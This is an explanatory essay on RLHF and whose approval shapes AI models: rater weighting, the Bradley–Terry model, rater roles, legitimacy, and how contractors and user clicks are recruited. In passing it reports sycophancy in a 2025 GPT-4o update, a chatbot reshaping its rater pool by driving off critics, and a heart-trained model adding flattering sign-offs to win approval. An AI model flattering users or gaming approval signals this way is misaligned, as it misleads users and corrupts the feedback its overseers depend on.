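# Whose approval counts when an AI is trained or rewarded by a population of raters

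## What does it mean to train an AI on the approval of a group?

An AI developer can train a system on a measured outcome or on somebody's approval. A chess program can learn from won and lost games, and a coding model from whether its programs pass their tests. A tactful letter or a fair summary of a political dispute has no comparable outcome to measure, so developers ask people which of two outputs they prefer and train the system to produce more of the kind they prefer. Such a training target is called an approval-based objective. The people who judge the outputs are called raters, a term that also covers AI models doing the same job, and the rater pool is all the raters whose judgments a developer accepts at a given time.

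The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as one part of post-training, the work developers do on a language model after it has learned to predict text. The other parts are imitation of good examples and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. RLHF mostly shapes style and the qualities that are hard to quantify.

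An AI trained on the approval of a group follows the preferences of its raters, mixed in proportions that the developer may never have chosen or even counted. People often call these "human preferences", which is imprecise.

### From one overseer to many raters

The simplest case has a single rater. In 2014 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an "approval-directed" agent. Before it acts, the agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action if the overseer thought about it at length, and it takes the action with the highest expected rating. An approval-directed chess player would pick the move its overseer would think best, while a goal-directed one would pick the move most likely to win, so the overseer's judgment limits how well the approval-directed agent plays. Christiano accepted that limit because the design seemed to tolerate mistakes, in that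 a careless overseer would get a careless agent rather than one working hard towards the wrong goal.

Even with one overseer, the rating scale matters. Suppose the agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer always gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0, the agent drives across, because crossing is 99% likely to be the best action. The ratings don't reflect how bad a collapse would be. Developers lose similar information when they pool the choices of many people.

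Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) brought learning from approval to modern neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's choices between pairs of video clips one or two seconds long. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, for which nobody had written a reward function. Their mathematics refers to a single "human overseer", but several contractors compared the clips in the experiments. The fitting procedure also assumes a 10% chance that the human answers at random, which accounts for occasional mistakes but not for careful raters who want different things.

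The question of what an overseer would approve of is at least definite when there is only one overseer, but it has no answer for thousands of them until somebody decides how to combine their judgments.

### How RLHF turns comparisons into behaviour

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the method that later work followed. The method produced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI broke each ranking into pairs. OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model, which is a language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single number predicting how much raters would approve of an answer. Finally,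 the language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

The link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability that a rater picks A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

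Say A has a reward of 2 and B has a reward of 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Rewards of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, because the formula, like the one used for chess ratings, depends only on the difference. Comparisons can therefore reveal only differences in reward (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026).

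Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the collected choices most probable, by maximising

$$\sum_{\text{comparisons}} \log \sigma\big(r(\text{winner}) - r(\text{loser})\big)$$

The sum runs over comparisons, and no term in it identifies a rater. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each, so there was usually no vote on a given pair. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and fitting the reward model resolved their disagreements. *PEBS* (2026), a proposal for correcting reward models rater by rater, describes the result as a fit to an average rater who matches no actual rater.

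Reinforcement learning then maximises the expected reward minus a penalty. The penalty is τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model's distribution of answers and the starting model's, which is a standard measure of how far apart the two distributions are. It discourages the model from drifting into odd text that happens to score well. The exact solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/τ), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. When τ is small, a modest difference in reward therefore produces a very large difference in behaviour.

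Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. They still pool the comparisons, so it still matters who supplied them.

### From population to influence

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) separates three roles a rater can have (extending the designers' judgment, supplying evidence, holding authority). It also lists the decisions that every RLHF annotation project makes: which raters to select, how to instruct them, how to validate their work and how to aggregate it. The list should also include how much each selected rater actually rates, though nobody quite decides this.

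*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early Anthropic project in which several stages of selection determined whose approval counted. Anthropic recruited raters largely through Amazon's piecework platform, Mechanical Turk, where it admitted only workers who lived in the United States and held the platform's "master" qualification. It set these limits after spot-checks suggested that the general and international workforce gave worse data, though the researchers did not study this systematically. Roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data. The researchers reviewed those 20 on the sophistication and variety of their conversations, not on the quality of their choices. They also kept a list of favoured workers and banned a few others. Finally, they dropped every comparison marked with the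 weakest level of preference and counted the rest equally.

A simple formula keeps track of what such a chain does. Let r_i(y) be the reward that rater i would assign to answer y. The pooled objective is roughly

$$R(y) = \sum_i w_i\, r_i(y)$$

where the weights w_i add up to one. Each w_i is a rater's effective weight, the share of influence left after participation, filtering and aggregation. One can write it as a product:

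$$w_i \propto a_i \times n_i \times s_i \times m_i$$

Here a_i is 1 if the developer admits the person and 0 otherwise, n_i is the number of comparisons the person makes, s_i is the share of them that passes quality checks, and m_i is any multiplier applied when the data are combined. If a rater makes 40 comparisons, 90% of them pass, and the multiplier is 1, the rater's weight is 36. For nearly everyone alive, a_i is 0. Instructions to raters are not part of the weights because they change what a person rewards, r_i, rather than how much that person counts.

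Theoretical work often starts by giving every rater equal weight. For instance, *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) defines the pooled probability that A beats B as the plain average over all n raters. A real dataset matches that definition only if everyone rates equally often or someone corrects for the difference. A rater's weight can also depend on how many answers they rank at once. For InstructGPT, a contractor who ranked nine answers produced 36 pairs, while one who ranked four produced 6. Ouyang and colleagues divided by the number of pairs, which gave every ranking the same total weight, but they did this to keep the reward model from overfitting, not for fairness between contractors.

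### Two equal groups, unequal weight

If 100 frequent raters make 40 comparisons each and 100 occasional raters make 10 each, the frequent raters are half of the group but supply 4,000 of the 5,000 labels, or 80%. Suppose the system must choose between a brief answer and a thorough one. The frequent raters value the brief answer 1 unit more, while the occasional raters value the thorough one 2 units more.

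If each group had half the weight, the brief answer's advantage would be 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, and the thorough answer would win. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the advantage is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = +0.4, and the brief answer wins. The members of each group and their preferences are the same in both cases. The ratings differ only because of who ends up doing the rating, which is a selection effect.

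A Bradley–Terry fit to the same labels picks the same winners. Frequent raters choose the brief answer 73% of the time and occasional raters choose it 12% of the time, so it wins 61% of the pooled comparisons. It would win 43% if both groups rated equally often. Reinforcement learning then magnifies the gap. If τ is 0.1 and the starting model is equally likely to write either answer, then in the exact solution the trained model writes the brief one about 99% of the time, compared with about 5% under equal participation.

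The 80% in this example is realistic. The 20 workers at Anthropic are one real case of lopsided participation. Another is *WebGPT* (2021), on a question-answering model that could browse the web, where 5 of 56 contractors provided around half the data. Lopsided participation distorts the result only where frequent raters want something different from the others. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) summarised its data twice, first counting every comparison equally and then every annotator equally, and the figures differed by less than one point in each category. A developer who records who rated what can easily run the same check.

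The weighted sum is also only an approximation. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that standard RLHF also multiplies each rater's weight by the variance of that rater's choices, so the weight shrinks as the rater chooses more decisively. The proof assumes linear preferences and a bell-curve distribution of differences between answers. The variance is 0.24 for someone who picks the same side of a pair 62% of the time, and 0.02 for someone who picks it 98% of the time.

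In their example, 70% of people prefer one option by 1 unit, and 30% dislike it by 10 units. The option leaves the average person 2.3 units worse off, yet it wins 51% of comparisons, so RLHF gives it the higher reward. Raising the 10 to 1,000 changes almost nothing, because the people who dislike the option already reject it nearly every time. Christiano's bridge had the same problem. This isn't clearly a defect, since elections also ignore how strongly people feel and many people think that is fair. But it does make "the average preference of the raters" the wrong description of what RLHF learns. Aouad and colleagues propose a different loss function, which in simulations cut disagreement with the true average preference from 12% to 8%, though their guarantee for it requires people's tastes to be distributed symmetrically around the mean.

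### Four ways the weights can move

The weight given to each rater's approval can shift through the developer's choice, self-selection, deception by raters, or action by the AI itself. These causes are worth distinguishing because a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

Developers change how much each group's approval counts whenever they change which raters they include or how they combine sources of feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This in effect gave ChatGPT's users a larger share of the rater pool. Although no user had done anything improper, the new model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts, and the company began to withdraw it three days after release. OpenAI believes that this change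 and others made at the same time weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Self-selection can influence whose approval counts without anyone deciding that it should. Most people who use a chatbot never click thumbs up or down, and those who do may differ from those who don't. How raters are paid can also affect how much their approval counts. Bai and colleagues found that Mechanical Turk workers, whom the platform paid by the task, produced data much faster than workers they could pay by the hour on another platform, and supplied about 80% of the datasets.

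Deception can distort either the weights or the judgments in the formula. A person with many fake identities gains weight, while a real rater who misreports a judgment keeps the same weight but supplies a false r_i. Counting each account once would limit a prolific rater's influence but give more influence to anyone who can open a hundred accounts.

The AI can also change how much each rater's approval counts, because a chatbot that learns from its users' ratings affects which users stay to rate it. If its manner drives critical users away, the average rating rises even though no one thinks better of it. Christiano's agent is partly protected from this because it takes the action its overseer approves of beforehand, not the one that will earn praise afterwards. But it may also change its overseer if the present one approves, and Christiano relied on overseers to approve such changes as the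 systems grew more capable.

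## Why should a rater's judgment count at all?

How much weight each rater should have depends on which of Coyne's three roles the raters play, so a developer can't determine it just by calculating their effective weights. In the extension role, raters stand in for the system's designers, who don't have time to judge every answer themselves. In the evidence role, they help the designers learn a fact about the world or what a community thinks. In the authority role, they have some right to settle the matter because they represent a population.

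The roles differ most when designers disagree with raters. Designers who use raters as stand-ins can overrule them. Designers who use raters as evidence should treat the disagreement as a reason to doubt their own view, though they may still conclude the raters are wrong. If the raters have authority, designers should normally follow the raters' decision even when they think it is mistaken.

Each role also calls for running the project differently. The table follows Coyne's advice, with the evidence role split in two because surveying opinion works differently from searching for facts.

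| Role | Who belongs in the pool | What to ask | How to check the work | How to combine judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Compare with the designers' own labels or with other raters | One verdict per item, with disagreement treated as noise |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Compare raters with one another | Usually one verdict per item |
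| Evidence about community views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither comparison is suitable | The percentage on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative sample of the population | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither comparison is suitable | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as the usual starting point |

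Agreement between raters is a sensible check only when the question has one right answer. In an opinion survey, disagreement is part of the result. An election has no right answer either, but officials still check that voters are eligible and vote only once.

### One dissenting rater

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether their country should admit fewer refugees, and the chatbot argues that it should. Ten raters judge whether the answer is harmful. Seven say it isn't and three say it is. One of the three, Maya, came to the country as a refugee.

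If the raters' job is to extend the designers' judgment, and the designers think the answer is harmless, Maya has made a mistake. The designers might explain their policy to her, and stop using her if she keeps departing from it. OpenAI's InstructGPT project mostly worked this way. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model "to our preferences", and they used 75% agreement with their own judgments as a soft cut-off when choosing contractors. The number of raters on each side doesn't matter here, so if the designers thought the answer was harmful, Maya would be right even though the seven disagreed with her.

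Now suppose the designers want to know whether the answer actually harms people. Assume that each rater is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, and that the answer was equally likely to be harmful or harmless to begin with. The other nine raters, who split seven to two in favor of "harmless", make it 88% likely that the answer is harmless. Maya's judgment lowers that to 84%, so it counts as evidence, but fairly weak evidence.

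Condorcet's jury theorem says that if raters judge independently and are each right more often than wrong, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, warn against relying on it too heavily. Real voters almost never judge independently, and they aren't always right more often than wrong. Versions with weaker assumptions exist, but a developer would have to show that those assumptions hold too. The theorem also applies equally well to a large panel of experts, so it doesn't favour asking the public. And it assumes that the question has a correct answer, which people may doubt when the question is a moral one.

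Maya may also know more than the others about what such an answer can lead to. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that people in an affected position can often see harms that outsiders miss. If that is right, a developer looking for harms needs a varied pool of raters more than a proportionate one, and giving Maya's judgment the same weight as everyone else's fails to make use of what she knows.

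If the designers want to know what the community thinks, Maya's rating is one response in a survey. It raises the estimated share of people who find the answer harmful from 22% to 30%. The developer should train on that share, because a single label of "harmless" would hide the disagreement the survey was meant to measure.

If the raters have authority, Maya was outvoted, which doesn't mean she misjudged anything. Designers who privately agree with her must still accept the result. Majority rule is easier to accept for people who lose some votes and win others. If refugees lose every vote that concerns them, their votes may need extra weight for the process to be fair.

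Coyne thinks political controversies fall under authority. His example is whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. He accepts that there is a fact about who won, but argues that the decision whether to answer needs democratic input. This is harder to accept than the refugee case, since a majority could vote to stop a chatbot from stating a plain fact. Coyne allows that the raters' discretion may have limits, and it should probably be limited here.

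### Mixing the roles

Raters could serve as both evidence and authority. Coyne borrows a comparison from the philosopher David Estlund, who thinks people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because a lottery picks their members. Extension can't be combined with authority, because screening raters for agreement with the designers removes the independence that authority requires. Extension usually conflicts with evidence too, unless the designers' own aim is to follow the facts or the community's opinion.

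Projects that mix roles carelessly can defeat their own purpose. Suppose the designers want to survey opinion on the refugee answer but drop every rater who disagrees with them. If they think the answer is harmless, the share of raters who find it harmful falls from 30% to zero. Coyne finds milder cases in published work. For example, Bai and colleagues let Anthropic's raters decide what "harmful" meant, but also kept a chat channel for discussing hard cases, which diluted the raters' judgment with the researchers' own. Coyne concedes that the researchers may have needed the channel to run the project.

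Vague instructions cause a related problem, which Coyne calls fragmentation. OpenAI told its contractors to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves open whose idea of harm to use. Maya could reasonably use OpenAI's, her neighbours' or her own. If raters choose differently, the dataset combines answers to different questions. Coyne suggests this may partly explain why raters so often disagree.

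Coyne treats misattribution as an especially serious failure. It occurs when a developer presents its raters as independent experts or representatives of the public while keeping control of the result. If an answer then harms someone, part of the blame seems to shift to the raters, although the developer made the important decisions.

Coyne proposes that developers replace the single overall judgment with separate ratings for each dimension, each collected in the way that suits it. The designers can settle the chatbot's tone, since they own the product and no tone is objectively correct. People with relevant knowledge can check a claim about a medicine's dosage, a survey can establish what a community finds offensive, and a representative sample can decide how the chatbot should handle political disputes. This costs more than a single round of ratings, but Coyne cites some evidence that rating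 each aspect separately gives better results.

The dimensions can conflict, as when an accurate answer is also offensive, so somebody has to set their relative weights. Coyne replies that a single overall rating already contains hidden weights, and that developers can ask whether designers, evidence or representatives should determine the weights. This is fair, but it gives a great deal of power to whoever makes that last decision. A developer could assemble a perfectly representative panel on political questions and then give its ratings almost no weight.

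### Who is entitled to decide?

Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* that better moral philosophy wouldn't settle who has the authority to choose an AI's values. Even if someone discovered the true moral theory, they probably couldn't persuade everyone else, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about how to live. Building the theory into a powerful AI would impose it on those who disagree. Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people with different values can accept as fair, and argues that voting and public discussion can make such principles binding in a way that good arguments alone can't.

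RLHF doesn't by itself make raters' judgments legitimate. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, argue that RLHF and its main alternatives provide neither enough evidence nor enough political legitimacy for an AI's answers to disputed moral questions. Steingrüber and Baum reply that RLHF is a technique for putting values into a model and doesn't determine whose values those are. The ratings could come from hand-picked experts or from everyone the model affects.

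The simplest answer is that the developer decides, because it owns the model, its reputation suffers when the model behaves badly, and everyone knows whom to hold responsible. Anthropic takes roughly this position. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith set out the values the company wants its Claude models to have and call the document the "final authority" on its vision for them. They also argue that humans must be able to correct an AI whose training may have gone wrong. That is a good reason for someone to keep the power to intervene, but it doesn't give the company special standing on political questions such as refugee policy.

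Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, objects that publishing a set of values doesn't make a company accountable to the people those values affect. Abiri argues that defending Anthropic on the grounds that someone has to decide, and that it at least decides thoughtfully, confuses transparency with legitimacy. Abiri adds that Anthropic knew it had an alternative, because it had earlier trained a model on principles gathered from about 1,000 Americans. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, point out that different people write, enforce and interpret a state's constitution, while Anthropic does all three for Claude's and can revise the text when it likes. Both articles cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution".

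The developer's best reply is that nobody has to use its product. Steingrüber and Baum imagine an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat. They think it coerces its owner no more than a supermarket that stocks only vegan food coerces its customers, provided the owner can easily switch assistants or shop in person. The reply fails if one assistant becomes the standard way to shop, or if every assistant on the market has similar values. It is also weak for people who never chose the AI, such as patients whose hospital relies on it. Steingrüber and Baum favour a mixture of expert judgment and public input, at least in some settings, along with safeguards against AI monopolies.

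### Users and everyone else

Users have a natural claim to be counted, since they live with the answers and often know best what helps them. But what they choose may not be good for them or for anyone else. The users whose clicks made GPT-4o more flattering, for example, really did approve of its answers. Gabriel notes that people sometimes want things that harm them, and that some of their preferences are about how other people should live. People who have been deprived may also have lowered their expectations, so an AI that satisfies their preferences would help keep them deprived.

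One response is to follow the choices users would make if they were rational and well informed. Somebody then has to correct the choices they actually made, and Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, ask whether developers could abuse such corrections to remove inconvenient feedback. They also consider giving different groups different AIs. That would help with matters of taste, but not when a government needs a single system for all its citizens. AIs with different goals might also come into conflict.

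It also leaves out people who don't use the system. The refugees in the earlier example may never open the chatbot, but its answers could influence how its users vote. Conitzer and colleagues therefore start from the "stakeholder population", meaning everyone the system will affect. This includes small children and animals, whom other people might have to represent. Gabriel gave a reason for starting there in a 2025 talk at the University of Oxford, saying that an AI's operation needs to be justifiable to the people it affects.

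Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences or judgments into one decision. They expect the resulting system to be fairer and to have more public support. They also expect better answers on matters of fact, because a varied group is less likely to miss something important.

A varied group of raters can contradict itself. Suppose everyone agrees that a chatbot should give an answer only if it is both safe and helpful. One rater thinks a particular answer is safe but unhelpful, another thinks it is helpful but unsafe, and a third thinks it is both safe and helpful. A majority then considers the answer safe and a majority considers it helpful, yet a majority would withhold it. Conitzer and colleagues reply that social choice theorists have studied this problem for decades and have ways around it, such as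 choosing the consistent set of judgments closest to what people reported. A developer can't avoid the problem by ignoring it. An and Du (2026) note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that systems trained on many people's preferences already apply some rule for combining them, often one that nobody has examined.

A harder objection is that everyone affected may agree on very little. Gabriel suggests human rights as common ground, because people from many traditions accept them for different reasons. But the rights with the widest support mostly forbid serious harms, and they wouldn't settle how a chatbot should discuss refugee policy. Steingrüber and Baum argue that principles everyone accepts may be too minimal to regulate an AI, while adding more again imposes values on people who reject them. Majority voting can settle the remaining questions, but only for people who accept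 that a fair vote binds the losers.

Even a fair vote needs rules about whose vote counts and for how much. Equal votes seem wrong when one person might lose their home and another would be mildly annoyed. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that draws on the philosopher John Broome, defends respecting claims in proportion to their strength. Someone would then have to measure how strong each claim is. Steingrüber and Baum call this kind of difficulty a bootstrapping problem, because the procedure meant to justify the values needs its own justification. Developers who decide by themselves face the same problem, so it is not a reason to leave the decision to them.

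### Choosing raters by lot

Nobody can ask everyone affected, so somebody has to select a smaller group. Conitzer and colleagues suggest elections, delegation, or the lotteries that organisers of citizens' assemblies use to draw representative panels. A lottery stops the developer from picking people who agree with it, and can give everyone the same chance of serving.

The main objection is that nobody elected the raters or can vote them out. Coyne concedes that one randomly chosen person would have little authority over the rest of us, but finds it easier to accept that a representative group could have some. He builds on philosophers who would select legislators by lot. The argument depends on the group being representative, which a lottery doesn't guarantee. In a random panel of 100, a minority that makes up 1% of the population has a 37% chance of having no members. Organisers can reserve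 places for small groups, but they then have to decide which groups deserve them. If most of the people invited decline, the panel is also made up of those who like this sort of work.

Another objection is that some raters work for the developer, which sets their tasks and can dismiss them, and it is hard to see how employees could have authority over their employer. Coyne replies that organisations can create bodies with power over themselves, as governments do when they set up independent agencies. On this view, raters gain authority when they are a random or representative sample and the developer consents to be bound by them, which it can do through the way it designs their role.

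This answers the objection in principle, but the comparison holds only if the raters are actually independent of the developer. Laws often stop a minister from dismissing the head of an independent agency over an unwelcome decision. If a developer can discard ratings it dislikes, or replace the people who gave them, the ratings are only advice and the developer keeps all its authority.

Coyne may be too generous in counting "jury learning", a 2022 method from Mitchell Gordon and colleagues, as a clear example of the authority role. The method models each rater individually and lets whoever runs the system choose which groups decide and in what proportions. By Coyne's own conditions, this looks closer to extension, because the developer chooses who decides. The developer usually chooses the questions too. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that stakeholders have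 legitimate interests in decisions at many stages of an AI's development, not just in the choice between two finished answers.

Conitzer and colleagues propose training a model to predict how different people would rate an answer, then holding a simulated vote among a representative sample of them. Whether this could replace a real vote depends on the raters' role. If they are there to supply evidence about public opinion, an accurate simulation is as good as a survey and much cheaper. But accuracy isn't enough if they are there to exercise authority. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) argues that even if an AI could predict an election result with certainty, announcing the winner wouldn't replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting.

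## Who rates today's models, and how are they chosen?

Most people who rate commercial AI models are contractors who applied for paid work or users who happened to press a button under an answer. AI models also do some of the rating, and a few thousand members of the public have taken part in one-off consultations. Almost no raters are chosen by election or lottery.

### Contractors

OpenAI hired the roughly 40 contractors who worked on InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. Applicants took a test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked answers, wrote replies to delicate prompts and named the groups for which they felt able to judge sensitive text. OpenAI favoured those whose flags and rankings matched its researchers'. Only 19 contractors answered a later survey about themselves. Of those 19, about 22% were Filipino, 22%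 Bangladeshi and 17% American. Roughly three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a degree. More than 96% of the project's dataset was in English.

Meta described its screening more fully in its 2023 paper on the Llama 2 models. Applicants took four tests. The first covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. In the second, on sensitive topics and ranking answers, they had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the questions. In the third, they had to agree with Meta's staff on more than 26 of 31 gradings and rankings. The fourth was a writing test. Tests like these remove careless applicants, but they also remove careful ones who disagree with Meta's staff, and a low score doesn't distinguish between the two. Like OpenAI, Meta was hiring people to extend its own judgment, which is sensible as long as the results aren't presented as the public's preferences.

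Platforms where people find rating work let customers filter workers before any test. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed ChatGPT users through the research platform Prolific and admitted only people who reported fluent English, had at least ten earlier submissions and had an approval rate of 95% or more. These are ordinary settings, and a developer who uses them relies on the judgments of earlier customers, because people whose work was often rejected, fairly or not, never see the task.

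Contractor workforces have grown much larger since InstructGPT. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media, describes an OpenAI project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and rate and critique the chatbot's replies. Leaked documents show that part of their job is to make ChatGPT less flattering and to stop it from presenting itself as if it were human. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, so Project Lily has at most about one contractor per million users. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models.

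In this arrangement, contractors judge the answers to users' questions. Someone who asks ChatGPT about their divorce doesn't get to rate the advice unless they press a feedback button, and the contractor who rates it can't see their username. The contractor may miss things about the person's situation that would change the rating. But an outsider is probably a better judge of flattery, because people are bad at marking down answers that praise them.

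A second article by Cox, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), reports that OpenAI's projects can include more than 10,000 contractors. Other firms do much of the hiring. Two of Cox's sources worked for Mercor, which told 404 Media that it hires people for their "expertise and judgement" and removes anyone it catches using AI to do the work. Some contractors only review other contractors' work. How much a rater's judgments count can therefore depend on the opinion of another contractor, and the developer may never have met either of them.

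Firms like Mercor recruit specialists because a generalist can judge whether a letter is tactful but usually can't judge whether a diagnosis is right. Specialists cost more, and Mercor said in late 2025 that its contractors earned over $85 an hour on average. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes Kenyan data labelers who often earn a few dollars a day. Besides rating chatbots, they also moderate content and describe images and video. One large employer in Nairobi, the labeling company Sama, has had contracts with Meta and OpenAI.

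General data work in the United States pays much closer to the minimum wage than to Mercor's average. The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers and interviewed 15 for their report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, and a quarter of respondents relied on public assistance. About two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. A worker on the median wage and hours who also waits three unpaid hours a week effectively earns $13.60 an hour, which falls to $11.80 with eight unpaid hours.

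These conditions affect who stays in the rater pool. Irregular work at $15 an hour suits people who need flexible hours or have few alternatives, and their tastes in chatbot answers may differ from other people's. The conditions probably also affect the ratings. In a union survey, more than half of the workers who had a target time for each task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% of workers said they regularly received tasks they lacked the training for. Unhappy workers may have been more likely to respond, so the true figures could be lower. But even somewhat lower figures would give a developer reason to doubt that its raters had read both answers properly.

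### Users who press a button

ChatGPT's users are far more numerous and varied than its contractors. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) estimated in *How People Use ChatGPT* that about 10% of the world's adults used it by July 2025. Among active users whose names suggested a gender, the share with typically masculine names fell from around 80% in the first few months after release to 48% by June 2025. User ratings therefore probably came mostly from men in early 2023 but not in 2025, and this shift didn't require OpenAI to change any rules. Age gaps have narrowed less. Among adult users who gave their age, those aged 18 to 25 sent about 46% of the messages.

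Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Why don't people use chatbots?*, surveyed 5,119 American adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026, and 51% said they never use chatbots. The figure was 34% for adults under 30 and 77% for those aged 65 and over. Of the people who never use chatbots, 76% gave distrust of the chatbots' accuracy as a reason, and 45% called it a major reason. Roughly 39% of American adults therefore avoid chatbots at least partly because they don't trust the answers. They would presumably be demanding raters, but a developer that relies on its users' clicks gets no feedback from them.

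Users rate only a small fraction of chatbot responses. The best public figures come from inside two companies. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied a coding assistant that Google's own developers use, where every response has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The study sampled 372 developers who had each made more than ten requests over nine weeks. They had about 6,300 conversations with the assistant and rated only about 200 of the roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. The ratings fell in about 120 conversations, so even if each of these belonged to a different developer, two thirds of the sample never rated a response in those nine weeks.

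Nam and colleagues had an AI model classify the tone of what the developers typed next. It found negative sentiment in about 7% of turns and positive sentiment in about 1%. That is around 2,500 negative turns, compared with 200 clicks of either kind. The classifier agreed with human labels only 75% of the time. Still, a company that switched from counting clicks to classifying tone would take in the reactions of many more people, most of them annoyed.

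The rate was even lower at Meta, where users can hold a finger on a message from the Meta AI chatbot to add a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one. Hearts were most common where people were bonding with the AI, asking for recommendations or working on personal writing, and users often gave them when saying goodbye. Someone who used the chatbot for company probably had more influence on this feedback than someone who used it to check a tax rule.

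Outsiders know much less about how people who rate differ from people who don't, because usually only the company can see both groups. Cooper and Zafiroglu's May 2023 survey is one of the few attempts to compare them. Of the 526 respondents, daily ChatGPT users were more likely than others to click thumbs up or thumbs down, and people who had already used other AI tools were more likely to write comments. Both associations were weak. The respondents were mostly young and male, but the researchers recruited partly through their own social media accounts and warn that the sample doesn't represent ChatGPT's users.

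Among their respondents who pressed the thumbs buttons, 53% said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT, which is hard to reconcile with the company figures. People may overstate such habits. If they don't, a small number of habitual raters must supply a large share of the clicks, the same uneven participation that Anthropic saw among its paid workers. Many other users may not know they can give feedback. Of the 78 respondents who had given none through the interface, about a third said they hadn't known they could.

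Ratings also depend on what people use the chatbot for. Chatterji and colleagues found that users rate replies more highly when they ask for information or advice than when they ask for a piece of work, such as an email or code. A model's average rating could therefore rise because a larger share of its users' requests were for information or advice, even if its answers did not improve.

### How a rare click becomes a reward

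Meta trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart, using replies marked 1 if a user had given them a heart and 0 if not. This treated users who said nothing as withholding approval, although most had probably just moved on. Because hearts were rare, Meta raised their share of the training examples from about 0.1% to 10%. This gave the people who leave hearts about a hundred times their natural share of the data.

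Han and colleagues combined this reward with two others, for helpfulness and safety, which they had trained on annotators' judgments. They gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for hearts. In a live test, users gave 9.7% more hearts to the model with a hearts weight of 0.1 and 28% more to the one with 0.3. If the usual rate was about 0.1%, the 28% increase comes to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. Everyone who used that version got its bubblier tone, including the large majority who never give hearts. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and the researchers warn that a model trained too hard on hearts starts adding lines that attract them, like "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model also sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores, since people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that has refused their request.

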